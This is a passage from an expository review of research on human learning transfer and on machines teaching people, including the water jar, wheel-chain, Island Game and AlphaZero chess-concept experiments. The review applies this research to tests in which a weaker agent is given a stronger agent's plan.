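Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about when learning transfers from one task to another. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that practice in one task improves performance in another only to the extent that the tasks share identical elements. They had trained people to estimate quantities such as the areas of shapes, and the improvement carried over poorly to shapes of other sizes and kinds.

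The radiation studies seem to contradict Thorndike and Woodworth, since a fortress and a tumour have almost nothing in common. A defender could reply that the relations the two problems share are the identical elements. That would save the theory, but it wouldn't explain why people who have learned those relations often fail to use them until they get a hint.

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as transfer. Near transfer is to a similar task in similar circumstances, and far transfer is to a very different one. In 2002, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci pointed out that "far" can refer to many kinds of distance. They separated the content people transfer from the context, and divided context into subject matter, physical setting, time, purpose, social setting and medium. Two studies of far transfer can therefore test quite different things. In this scheme, the fortress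 experiments are far in subject matter but near in time and place. Giving a model a plan for the problem it is about to attempt is near on almost every dimension.

Distance in time and setting greatly affects transfer. In a second experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak had students read two stories, complete a questionnaire for an unrelated study, and then attempt the radiation problem either 30 minutes or a week later. Between 6% and 11% of each group solved it before the hint, a rate no higher than that of people who have read no story. Even students who had compared the stories did no better. After the hint, 65% of the 30-minute group and 42% of the one-week group had solved it.

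Unprompted transfer had already disappeared after half an hour, so Catrambone and Holyoak think that the change of context did more damage than the passage of time. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate, because context always changes somewhat as time passes. The earlier successes can also be read more sceptically. Some of the 30% who succeed without a hint may have guessed that the experimenter meant the story and the problem to be connected, because one followed the other in the same session.

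But with enough preparation, people can transfer a solution a week later without a hint. Instead of an open request to compare the stories, Catrambone and Holyoak gave students detailed questions about the stories' goals, obstacles and methods, and added a third case. They also reworded the radiation problem to mention that the rays must reach the tumour "all at once", a feature it shared with the stories. A week later, 74% of the 23 students solved it before any hint. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the third case. Students who only read the third case's solution did nearly as well as those who attempted it, so solving it did not appear essential.

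### Conditions for using a plan

People are more likely to notice that a plan is relevant if the new problem resembles the old one on the surface, as in the lightbulb experiment, or if they have compared several cases closely, as in the experiment with the one-week delay. Several of the 1980 experiments show that applying the plan depends on other conditions.

The solver must be able to turn the plan into specific actions. Gick and Holyoak wrote another version of the fortress story in which the general finds one road without mines and sends the whole army along it. In the medical problem, the matching solution is to send the rays down the oesophagus, and 70% of the students who read this version thought of an open passage like this. One student who read it understood that the doctor needed a single safe route but could not think of one in the body. A weak agent can likewise fail with a readable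 plan because it lacks one piece of knowledge needed to use it.

The plan probably also has to be complete. In another experiment, students read only the general's problem and proposed their own solutions before trying the radiation problem. Of the 22 who proposed sending small groups along different roads, 41% then found at least a partial version of the medical solution, compared with 76% of students who had read the general's solution in the experimenters' words. Many of the students' own versions were terse, and 10 of the 22 either did not make clear that the groups should arrive together or had them stop and regroup near the fortress. These omissions and errors may explain the difference, although students with flawed versions did about as well as the others. Alternatively, the useful idea may have got lost among the students' other suggestions, since they proposed about three each.

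Transfer also improves when the reasons behind the two solutions correspond, but it does not depend entirely on this. In one version of the story, the general wants to impress the dictator with a parade that people can see in every part of the country at once. The general again divides the army and sends it along different roads, and this is described in almost the same words, but the purpose is no longer to overcome a target. Among students who read this version, 49% found a full or partial version of the medical solution, compared with 76% for the original story and 8% for no story.

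Some readers can evidently borrow the solution without matching the reasoning that led to it. In one example from the first experiment's recordings, a student who had been reminded to use the story went straight to the idea of dividing the army and converted it into weak rays from several directions, without first comparing the two problems. Gick and Holyoak call this a solution-focusing strategy. A weak agent that used it could succeed with a plan whose reasons were wrong or missing, so its success would show that it could use the solution, but not that it had followed the argument for it.

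## When plans fail or mislead human learners

Sound reasoning can fail a plan-transfer test because the reader couldn't use the plan, and reasoning can pass even though it was poor or the reader never understood it. Both errors occur in research on human learners. In many of these studies, the researchers knew the original solution worked, so they could look for the cause of a failure in the explanation or the reader.

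### Missing a simpler method

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments with water jars. The solver has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and must measure out a given amount of water. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then uses it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people several practice problems that only this method could solve.

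He then gave them jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and asked for 18. The practised method still works, since 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but filling the 15-unit and 3-unit jars is much quicker, because 15 + 3 = 18. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while almost everyone in a control group used the short one. Psychologists call this tendency to stay with a familiar method a mental set, or the Einstellung effect.

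Luchins believed that one practice problem had as much effect as many. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this with 81 students, who did between 0 and 40 practice problems. The students then attempted two test problems that either method could solve, followed by one that only the short method could solve.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | Solved the problem that needs the short method |
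|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups averaged fewer than 14 people, so the individual percentages are rough, but more practice clearly made people less flexible. All but 2 of the 81 students solved both of the first two test problems, so someone who checked only their answers to those would have concluded that the practice did no harm. The practice reduced accuracy only when the practised method stopped working.

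Other conditions change the size of the effect. When Luchins had experimenters tell schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, only 3 of 98 (3%) solved the problem that needs the short method, compared with 42% in calmer conditions. Warning people "Don't be blind" led over half of them to use the simplest method on the remaining problems. In *Einstellung defused*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn weakened the effect by letting people work with real jars.

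A weak agent that receives a roundabout plan may behave like the practised students. Its success rate would look fine as long as the plan fitted the problems. To detect the harm, an experimenter has to record how the agent reached each answer and include some problems that the plan does not fit.

### Advice too general to act on

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya described general strategies, or heuristics, for solving unfamiliar problems, such as drawing a figure, examining special cases and first solving an easier related problem. Mathematicians recognise their own habits in the book, but attempts to teach the heuristics to students had disappointing results for decades. Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who spent years studying this difficulty, concluded that Pólya's descriptions are detailed enough for someone who already uses a strategy to recognise it, but not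 for anyone else to carry it out.

One of his examples is the advice to examine special cases, which he regards as a label for a dozen or more separate strategies. To find the sum of the first n odd numbers, it helps to try small values of n. The sums are 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, which suggest the formula n². To find what happens to the roots of a quadratic equation when its coefficients are written in reverse order, it helps to try equations that factorise easily, whereas trying 1, 2 and 3 as the coefficients doesn't help. For example, x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has roots 2 and 3, while 6x² − 5x + 1 = 0 has roots 1/2 and 1/3, which suggests that each root turns into its reciprocal. A student who has learned only "examine special cases" still has to discover which cases to examine.

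Schoenfeld tested more explicit teaching in a small experiment published in 1979. Seven university students worked on the same problems for the same length of time and saw the same solutions. Four also received a list of five strategies, with an explanation of where each solution used them. These four did better on a later test than the other three. Seven students are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that people can see good solutions repeatedly without learning a strategy they can use.

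Students also need to know when to abandon a strategy. Schoenfeld recorded more than a hundred attempts by high-school and college students at unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of them, the students chose an approach quickly and kept to it whether or not it was working. A plan that lists only the successful steps does not help with this decision, because it omits the dead ends and how the solver recognised them.

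A weak agent may likewise fail with a very general plan, even if the plan accurately describes excellent reasoning, because the agent lacks the specific strategies that the general words stand for.

### Steps that experts leave out

With practice, people perform many steps of a task automatically, and they tend to omit those steps when they explain it. Richard Clark, David Feldon and others have studied this problem through cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview methods. The interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks what they decide at each point, what the alternatives are and what evidence they use to choose.

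In a 2012 paper, Clark and colleagues compared a structured interview with ordinary explanation. Ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four did so from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one had the structured interview. The nine who were not interviewed left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interviewed surgeon gave a much more complete account, but some of the difference may have been due to the surgeon rather than the interview, since only one was interviewed.

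Learners appear to benefit from these fuller accounts. In a 2004 experiment by Velmahos and colleagues, 26 surgical interns learned to insert a catheter into a large vein. Some took a course that the researchers had built from a cognitive task analysis, and the rest learned in the traditional way, by watching and then doing. Those who took the course later averaged 12.6 on a 14-point checklist, and the others averaged 7.5. The course was also more organised than the traditional teaching, so the restored steps may not account for the whole difference.

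The sociologist Harry Collins found omissions that no interview could have recovered at the time. In 1974 he published a study of British laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Although the design was public and the original laser worked, no laboratory in his study built a working one from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one, and even that was not always enough.

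Collins later described one missing detail, which was that the wires from the capacitors to the electrodes had to be short. Early builders had kept them short without realising that it mattered. A visitor to a working laser might copy the short wires just as unknowingly, but someone who correctly followed a circuit diagram could make them too long and end up with a laser that did not work. Competing laboratories also held back information deliberately.

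Omissions like these also occur in the skills that AI agents write, and they limit what an extractor can do. A better summary can restore a missing step only if the strong agent wrote it in its trace or the extractor already knows that it is needed.

### Help that hinders skilled readers

Adding detail to fix omissions can make an explanation worse for readers who don't need the detail. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler, John Sweller and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect. In experiments they published in 2001, apprentices in mechanical trades learned to write programs for relay circuits. Some studied worked examples, while others spent the time solving problems. The worked examples were more effective at first, but their advantage disappeared as the apprentices gained experience, and eventually those who solved problems learned more.

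Kalyuga and colleagues attribute the reversal to the limits of working memory. Beginners have no method of their own, so a worked example saves them a long search. More experienced learners already have one and must compare each written step with what they know, which takes attention away from the task. In a 2025 analysis of 60 studies, Tetzlaff and colleagues found that more guidance improved learning by about half a standard deviation for people with little prior knowledge and reduced it by about 0.4 standard deviations for people with more.

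A language model does not have a human working memory, so the explanation may not apply to it. The pattern is still a reason for caution when comparing readers. The same detailed plan might produce a positive transfer gain for a very weak agent and a negative one for a moderately weak agent. The negative gain would show that the plan did not suit that agent, but not whether the strong agent had reasoned well.

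### A better wheel without a better theory

The opposite error occurs when people succeed with a borrowed solution that nobody involved understands. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) produced this error in the laboratory with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could slide towards the centre or the rim. Its speed depended on its moment of inertia, or resistance to turning, and on the starting position of its centre of mass. Moving the weights closer to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel speeds up more easily. Uneven weights can also help it start faster by putting its centre of mass in a favourable position.

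French university students took turns in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster and passed the settings and speeds of the last two to the next person. Students earned more if they and their successor did well. After their attempts, each answered ten questions about which of two wheels would reach the bottom first.

Across 14 chains, the average speed of the final wheel rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first participants to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so four handovers closed about 70% of the gap between the first participants and the best possible wheel. Understanding did not improve, as the average score on the questions was 4.6 at the start of the chains and 4.5 at the end. The settings served as a plan without reasons, and later participants could keep what worked and try small changes.

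In another 14 chains, each participant could also write a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. Speed rose at a similar rate, and understanding again barely changed. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 people who inherited one, only 6 received a theory that covered both the moment of inertia and the centre of mass. Another 15 received one about inertia alone, 17 one about the centre of mass alone, and 18 something irrelevant.

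The incomplete theories still changed what people learned. Those who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built balanced wheels. They did better on questions about inertia than people who inherited no theory, but worse on questions about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the reverse effect. The wheels' speeds alone would not have revealed these differences in understanding. Derex and colleagues traced them to the wheels people tried. Among participants without a theory, those who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same gap. These comparisons were exploratory and the groups were small, but they suggest that a partly correct explanation can stop its reader from discovering the rest.

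The experiment does not show that understanding was irrelevant. Olivier Morin, who studies cultural evolution, objected in an interview for Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect causal understanding is still understanding. The students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. Derex and colleagues also acknowledge that the students had useful intuitions, which probably sped up the improvement.

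### Copying needless steps

People also copy steps that contribute nothing to a result. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees with 16 children aged three and four. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of a puzzle box and pushed a tool into the hole beneath. She then opened a door at the front and used the tool there to pull out a reward. The hole on top led only to a barrier, so the first two steps were useless. Observers could see this if the box was transparent, but not if it was opaque.

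Half of the chimpanzees started with the opaque box. The typical animal in this group made 59% of its tool insertions in the useless hole. When the same animals moved to the transparent box, the figure fell to 6%. Those that started with the transparent box hardly used the hole, and mostly continued to ignore it when they moved to the opaque box.

The children copied the useless step with both boxes. Those who began with the opaque box made 71% of their insertions in the top hole, and 80% once they could see inside. Later researchers called this behaviour overimitation. Horner and Whiten tried to reduce any social pressure to copy. The experimenter told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward (a sticker), then left the room while a hidden camera recorded them.

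The children may have copied the step even though they could see it was useless. Other experiments had shown that children of this age can ignore irrelevant actions, for example when a demonstrator says "Oops" after making one. Horner and Whiten think the children probably paid more attention to the demonstrator's actions than the chimpanzees did, and may have taken those actions to be intentional.

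Tests of plan transfer could usefully include a needless step alongside the planted errors described earlier. If a weak agent skips the step and still succeeds, it has probably worked out what the other steps are for. If it carries out the step, the result is ambiguous, because an agent may follow instructions it knows are unnecessary. Ordinary success rates can't distinguish the two cases because an agent can succeed either way, just as the children who copied everything still got the sticker.

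A classroom experiment found a similar gap between using a method and understanding it. In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) taught 128 adolescents about physical quantities such as density, the ratio of mass to volume. One group learned the formulas and then practised them on a set of cases. The other had to invent formulas for the same cases before learning the standard ones. Both groups were equally good at using the formulas in word problems, but the second group more often recognised the same ratio structure in unrelated topics. A test with only word problems would have missed this difference.

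### The dispute over abstract examples

If people can succeed without understanding, the choice of test problem matters a great deal, as a long dispute over a mathematics experiment shows. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2008) taught university students a system of arithmetic with three elements. Combining any two elements gives one of the three, and one element, called the identity, leaves the others unchanged. The system works like addition on a clock with three hours.

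Some students learned the system from measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or completely full. They combined cups and worked out what was left over, so two-thirds and two-thirds gave one-third. Others learned it from arbitrary symbols and rules for combining them. For example, two circles make a diamond, and two diamonds make a circle. Both groups were then given a "children's game from another country", in which pictures of objects such as a vase combined by the same rules. Students were told that the rules were the same and were shown four examples.

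The groups had done about equally well on the material they studied, but on the game, students who had learned with symbols averaged 76% and those who had learned with cups averaged 44%. Students who studied two or three concrete examples did no better, and according to The Learning Scientists' *Do Concrete Examples Hinder Learning?*, all the groups taught with concrete examples scored at the level of guessing. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that concrete examples hinder transfer. Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) presented the result as a challenge to common classroom practice.

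Critics argued that the game favoured the students who had learned with symbols. The cups represent quantities, so students can solve problems with ordinary addition and subtraction, but neither the symbols nor the objects in the game represent quantities. Kaminski and colleagues replied that people who were given descriptions of the systems did not rate the symbols as significantly more similar to the game than the cups were. Lampinen and McClelland, in *Different Presentations of a Mathematical Concept Can Support Learning in Complementary Ways*, point out that these raters had not learned the rules, so they could have missed a structural difference that affected the students. For example, two-thirds of a cup is twice one-third, but a student who looks in the game for one object that is twice another won't find it.

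De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, tested the criticism by adding another target. They used the original materials with 105 Belgian students, but tested some on the game and others on a system of pizza slices.

| Learned with | Score on the children's game | Score on the pizza slices |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 75% | 73% |
| Cups | 50% | 84% |

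The original result held up on the game but reversed on the pizza slices. Each lesson worked better when the target resembled it. De Bock and colleagues also asked students to justify an answer in their own words. Lampinen and McClelland report that the students who had learned with symbols mentioned more ideas from the underlying mathematics, but still seemed to understand very little of it. Students could therefore score about 75% on the game with only a shallow grasp of the system.

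The cup lesson may also have been a poor example of concrete teaching. Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*, noticed that it used a full cup as the identity, so students had to accept that a full cup plus a full cup makes one full cup. An empty cup would have behaved much more like zero. The researchers replaced the full cup with an empty one and presented every task as a children's game. With 38 Swiss students in each group, the symbol group now scored 78% on the original kind of game and the cup group scored 73%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The cup group also did much better on the material it had studied, scoring 95% compared with 70%.

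Because Trninic and colleagues changed several things at once, they can't say which change mattered most, though they suspect it was the empty cup. They also point out that the earlier studies excluded students who scored below chance on the initial lesson. In their own data, this exclusion would have removed students only from the symbol group, which would have made symbols look better but not enough to change the outcome.

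The dispute weakens any claim that abstract explanations transfer better in general. It also shows how an evaluator could misjudge a strong agent's reasoning. The mathematics in the cup lesson was always correct, but it appeared to fail as a lesson until the researchers changed either the target or a detail of the presentation. An evaluator who tries one plan on one set of problems can't tell whether a low score comes from the reasoning, the wording of the plan or the choice of problems.

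### The two errors of the test

A false failure occurs when sound reasoning does not transfer. Examples include the written accounts of the TEA laser, the surgeons' unaided descriptions, Pólya's heuristics, and the original cup lesson when students tried to apply it to the children's game. Worked examples given to experienced learners can fail in the same way. The remedy depends on the cause. A plan with a missing step needs more detail, while an experienced reader may need a shorter plan. The experimenter can look for the cause by changing one thing and repeating the test. If adding a single step makes the plan work, the weak agent was able to follow the rest of it.

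A false pass occurs when the weak agent succeeds although the reasoning was poor or the agent did not understand it. In the wheel experiment, neither the sender nor the receiver had to know why a setting worked. The demonstrator at the puzzle box knew which steps mattered, but the children could get the sticker without working them out. The students who learned the symbol rules could also score well on the game with little understanding of the mathematics. Asking for the same result again would not have revealed this lack of understanding. Derex and colleagues detected it by asking participants to compare wheels they had not necessarily built, and Schwartz and colleagues detected it by using topics the lessons had not covered.

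The water jar case does not fit neatly under either error. The long method is valid, and people who learned it used it correctly and deserved a pass on the early problems. But learning it made them less likely to find a better method. When they failed a problem that the long method could not solve, their failure was not evidence against the reasoning behind the method, which had never applied to such a problem.

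Adding detail to a plan to reduce one error can increase the other. If the plan for the train problem states the relative speed, a weak agent that understands the method can no longer fail by converting the units wrongly, but an agent that doesn't understand the method can also reach the answer.

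## Teaching people what a machine has learned

In 1988 Donald Michie divided machine-learning systems into three classes. A weak system improves its own performance with data and need not explain anything. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in a form people can understand. An ultra-strong system teaches people, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data alone. The names do not refer to accuracy, so a weak system may predict better than any person.

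According to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-strong machine learning*, later definitions of machine learning tended to ignore comprehensibility because accuracy was easier to measure. Michie's third class offers a way to measure both, since a person's test score shows whether the explanation helped. Researchers who use this test give two groups of people the same examples, and give one group an explanation of what the machine learned from them. Both groups then answer new questions. The effect of the explanation is

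E = C_explained − C_self-taught

where C is a group's average score. This is the numerator of the transfer gain, with self-taught people as the control. A negative value is negative transfer, which this research calls a harmful explanation.

The teaching test is harder to pass than the usual plan-transfer test. Its questions are new, so nobody can copy an answer from the explanation, and people usually have to remember the explanation when they answer. The control group also learns from examples with known answers, so an explanation has to be more useful than practice.

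A person can show that they have understood an explanation by confirming or refuting it, as well as by performing better. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) count both kinds of evidence in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*. In one example, a system explains why an X-ray does not indicate Covid, and a senior radiologist objects that the explanation leaves out an opaque area in the right lung that is consistent with the disease. That explanation might well have failed a teaching test, because it could have led a trainee to miss a case. But the radiologist understood it well enough to find the fault, which is what an overseer needs to do.

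### A rule that people could use but not find

The first teaching experiments used inductive logic programming, a method that learns rules in the form of short logic programs. The system receives background knowledge and positive and negative examples, then searches for a program that implies all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It uses the same program to make predictions, so an explanation based on the program, unlike a reasoning trace, is guaranteed to be faithful if the program is translated accurately.

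Muggleton and colleagues used this method in the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Their participants could not work out a relational concept (one that depends on how things relate to each other) from examples alone, but they could apply the concept correctly once they had the definition the system had learned. The researchers concluded that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand from an abstract explanation. Plan transfer is most informative for concepts of this kind.

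### The cognitive window

A correct explanation may still be too complicated to help. In 1982 Michie suggested that people can understand a machine's output only if it falls within a "human window", whose limits depend on how much the brain can store and compute. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues developed this idea into a "cognitive window" with two conditions, which they tested with a simple game (*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, 2020).

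Their Island Game is equivalent to noughts and crosses but looks different. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources. Two players take territories in turn, and the winner is the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Ai and colleagues had found no consistent effect of explanations in earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, partly because many adults already played it well.

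A logic-learning program learned rules for how the first player can win. The rules rely on counting pairs. A pair is two of a player's pieces in a winning line whose third place is empty.

1. To win in one move, complete a line.
2. To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
3. To win in three moves, make one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and then follow rule 2.

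The first condition of the window concerns the size of the rule. Ai and colleagues treat learning as a search through all the rules that a person could build from the same parts. If a group of people can understand at most n clauses (the separate statements of a logic program), the largest set of rules they can search has the size

B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

Here m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic terms, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. The Island Game has m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2. Ai and colleagues estimated that n was 2 for people recruited online and 4 for a group of students, which gives limits of 1,024 and about one million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out in full, for which the same formula gives about 34 billion. The theory predicts that an explanation beyond a group's limit will do harm, because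 people will learn only part of the rule.

The second condition is that an explanation can help only if its rule takes less effort to apply than a solution that uses the fewest basic ideas, which in this game are making a move and recognising a win. Ai and colleagues estimate effort by adding up the symbols a person has to process at each step. A board position adds 10 to the total, for example, and working out one possible next position adds 34. Counting pairs saves a player from having to think through the opponent's replies, so rules 2 and 3 meet this condition. Rule 1 saves no effort, because the player has to look for a winning move either way.

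The window therefore predicts that explanations will make no difference to one-move wins, help with two-move wins and hurt with three-move wins. Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and tested them on 15 positions. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves for each and then finding out which was right. Half of the participants also saw an explanation in words and pictures. The final test used rotated and flipped versions of the original 15 positions.

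The main analysis covered 58 people whose first scores were close to average, 29 in each group. The explanations had no detectable effect on one-move wins, improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028), and worsened it on three-move wins (p = 0.005). A parallel experiment with students was too small to add much evidence, since only two of the nine people in its analysis were in the self-taught group.

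These results fit the theory, but they are not a fully independent test of it. Ai and colleagues estimated n from strategies that participants described in writing after the final test, so the size limit came partly from the experiment it was supposed to explain. The three-move positions were also harder to play, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a long rule from the effect of a hard problem. This is still another false failure, because the rule was correct and the people who saw it did worse.

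The written descriptions also suggest that people can benefit from a rule they cannot state. Online participants who received explanations gave 37 descriptions of their strategies for two-move positions, and 2 met the standard for high quality. The self-taught online group gave 33, and 1 met the standard. These figures probably understate what people knew, because the researchers preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves.

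### Teaching the parts first

A rule that is too large can be taught in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already in order. Participants used a balance to arrange pieces of fruit by weight. Some learned to merge before learning to sort, and others did the reverse. About half of each group received explanations of merging based on rules that a machine had learned.

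In the analysis of 79 people, those who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations did not significantly affect merging or sorting scores. The cognitive window had predicted that explanations would not help with merging, because the machine's rule took as much effort to apply as the simplest solution. But with only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

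The order of the lessons mattered even though every group had the same training examples. A plan for a complex task might likewise work better if the weak agent first masters its parts. A test that presents the whole plan at once would not show this.

### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting experiments, researchers had to design explanation templates by hand for each new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write the explanations instead. They wanted to teach active learning, which means choosing the most informative test or example.

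In the main task, a circuit contains exactly one broken gate, which prevents a bulb from lighting. The participant chooses a point at which to supply extra power. If the bulb lights, the fault lies before that point, and if it stays dark, the fault lies elsewhere. The best test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. With eight suspect gates, a four-four split provides one bit of information on average, while a one-seven split provides about 0.54 bits. Participants earned more points for more informative tests.

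A logic-learning system learned the strategy as five short programs. Two language models trained on code described these programs in English, and a reasoning model combined the descriptions into candidate explanations. Three language models then scored the candidates. The researchers checked the highest-scoring quarter and selected one explanation for each of three lessons.

The trial's final analysis covered 144 people in three groups. Forty taught themselves from examples with feedback, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then answered 15 questions, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches of an ordered list. The three subjects look different, but the same strategy works well in all three.

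Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect in any of the three subjects (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this group, people given expert explanations did better on circuits than those who taught themselves, by about one standard deviation (p = 0.046). The language models' explanations gave no such advantage. The researchers found similar patterns in the other two subjects after dividing people further by reading time. These analyses were exploratory, and testing several subgroups makes a chance finding more likely, so they are only weak evidence that the expert explanations worked.

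The judges' scores were a poor guide to which explanations would help people. The judges preferred the language models' explanations to the handmade ones from the Island Game, even though the handmade ones had helped people with two-move wins. Some judges also gave favourable scores to a faulty explanation of the circuit task. It recommended counting the gates before and after each test point, which does not work when a circuit branches.

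Ai and colleagues think the language models' explanations were too complicated for the task. The expert's third lesson was three sentences long, and its main point was to choose the test that makes the smaller group of gates as large as possible. The language model's version introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", then gave five steps and several reasons why they work.

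The language model's explanation for the second lesson also appears to contain an error, so length may not be the only problem. The lesson was about dividing the gates into two groups for a given test point. The expert's first group contains the gates that send all their power through the test point, but the language model's first group contains the gates that receive all their power from it. Both descriptions produce the same division in a single line of gates, but they can produce different divisions in a branching circuit.

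Suppose one branch contains only gate 1, and the other contains gate 2, the test point and gate 3, in that order. The bulb needs power from both branches. If it lights when the participant supplies power at the test point, gate 1 must be working, so gate 2 must be broken. The language model's instructions would leave both gates 1 and 2 as possible faults. Part of the failure to teach may therefore have come from a mistake in the explanation, and the trial can't separate the effect of that mistake from the effect of the explanation's length.

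### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

The experiments above taught strategies that people already knew. Researchers can also test whether people can learn from a machine something that no person knows. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player, but it does not write out its reasoning. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted ideas from its internal workings and tried to teach them to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

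AlphaZero chooses a move by using a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues collected positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in training. They then compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with others that it had considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that satisfies

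v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's internal activity t moves into the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a rejected one. The product measures how strongly the concept is present, so the formula requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the chosen continuation. The method favours lists in which most of the numbers are zero, which keeps each concept simple. Other positions that satisfy the same condition serve as examples of the concept.

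The method produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others.

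Students that trained on a concept's examples learned to choose AlphaZero's moves faster than students that trained on random positions from its games, so the examples taught something more specific than generally good chess. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because they did not consistently fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games.

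The teachability filter is a kind of transfer test with a weaker agent and a suitable control. But the student was so closely related to its teacher that it may have been able to learn concepts that would mean nothing to a person. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a network may differ from teaching people, so they also ran the experiment with grandmasters.

That experiment had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no verbal explanation or labels for the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports how many puzzles each player solved.

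| Grandmaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In a first-phase puzzle for one of the concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before training and two of the four new ones afterwards.

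Even the researchers could not say precisely what the puzzles for this concept had in common. The grandmasters had to find the pattern without a written plan by studying several examples, much as people form a schema by comparing stories. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can learn from a machine's choices, but not that anyone can put the reasoning behind those choices into words.

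All four players improved, but there was no control group. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random. The training may also have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely to affect players this strong, because they routinely look for such moves. In the experiments with student networks, they controlled for general improvement by training some networks on random positions. A similar control for people would be a group of equally strong players who study AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated positions.

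The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported standard error suggests. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but these numbers imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the concepts are not fully independent because each player studied several of them. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

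The scoring may have hidden some learning, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In the last phase, the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes but chose a different one. They had apparently learned to consider AlphaZero's idea without being convinced it was best.

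## Passing partial reasoning to a weaker model

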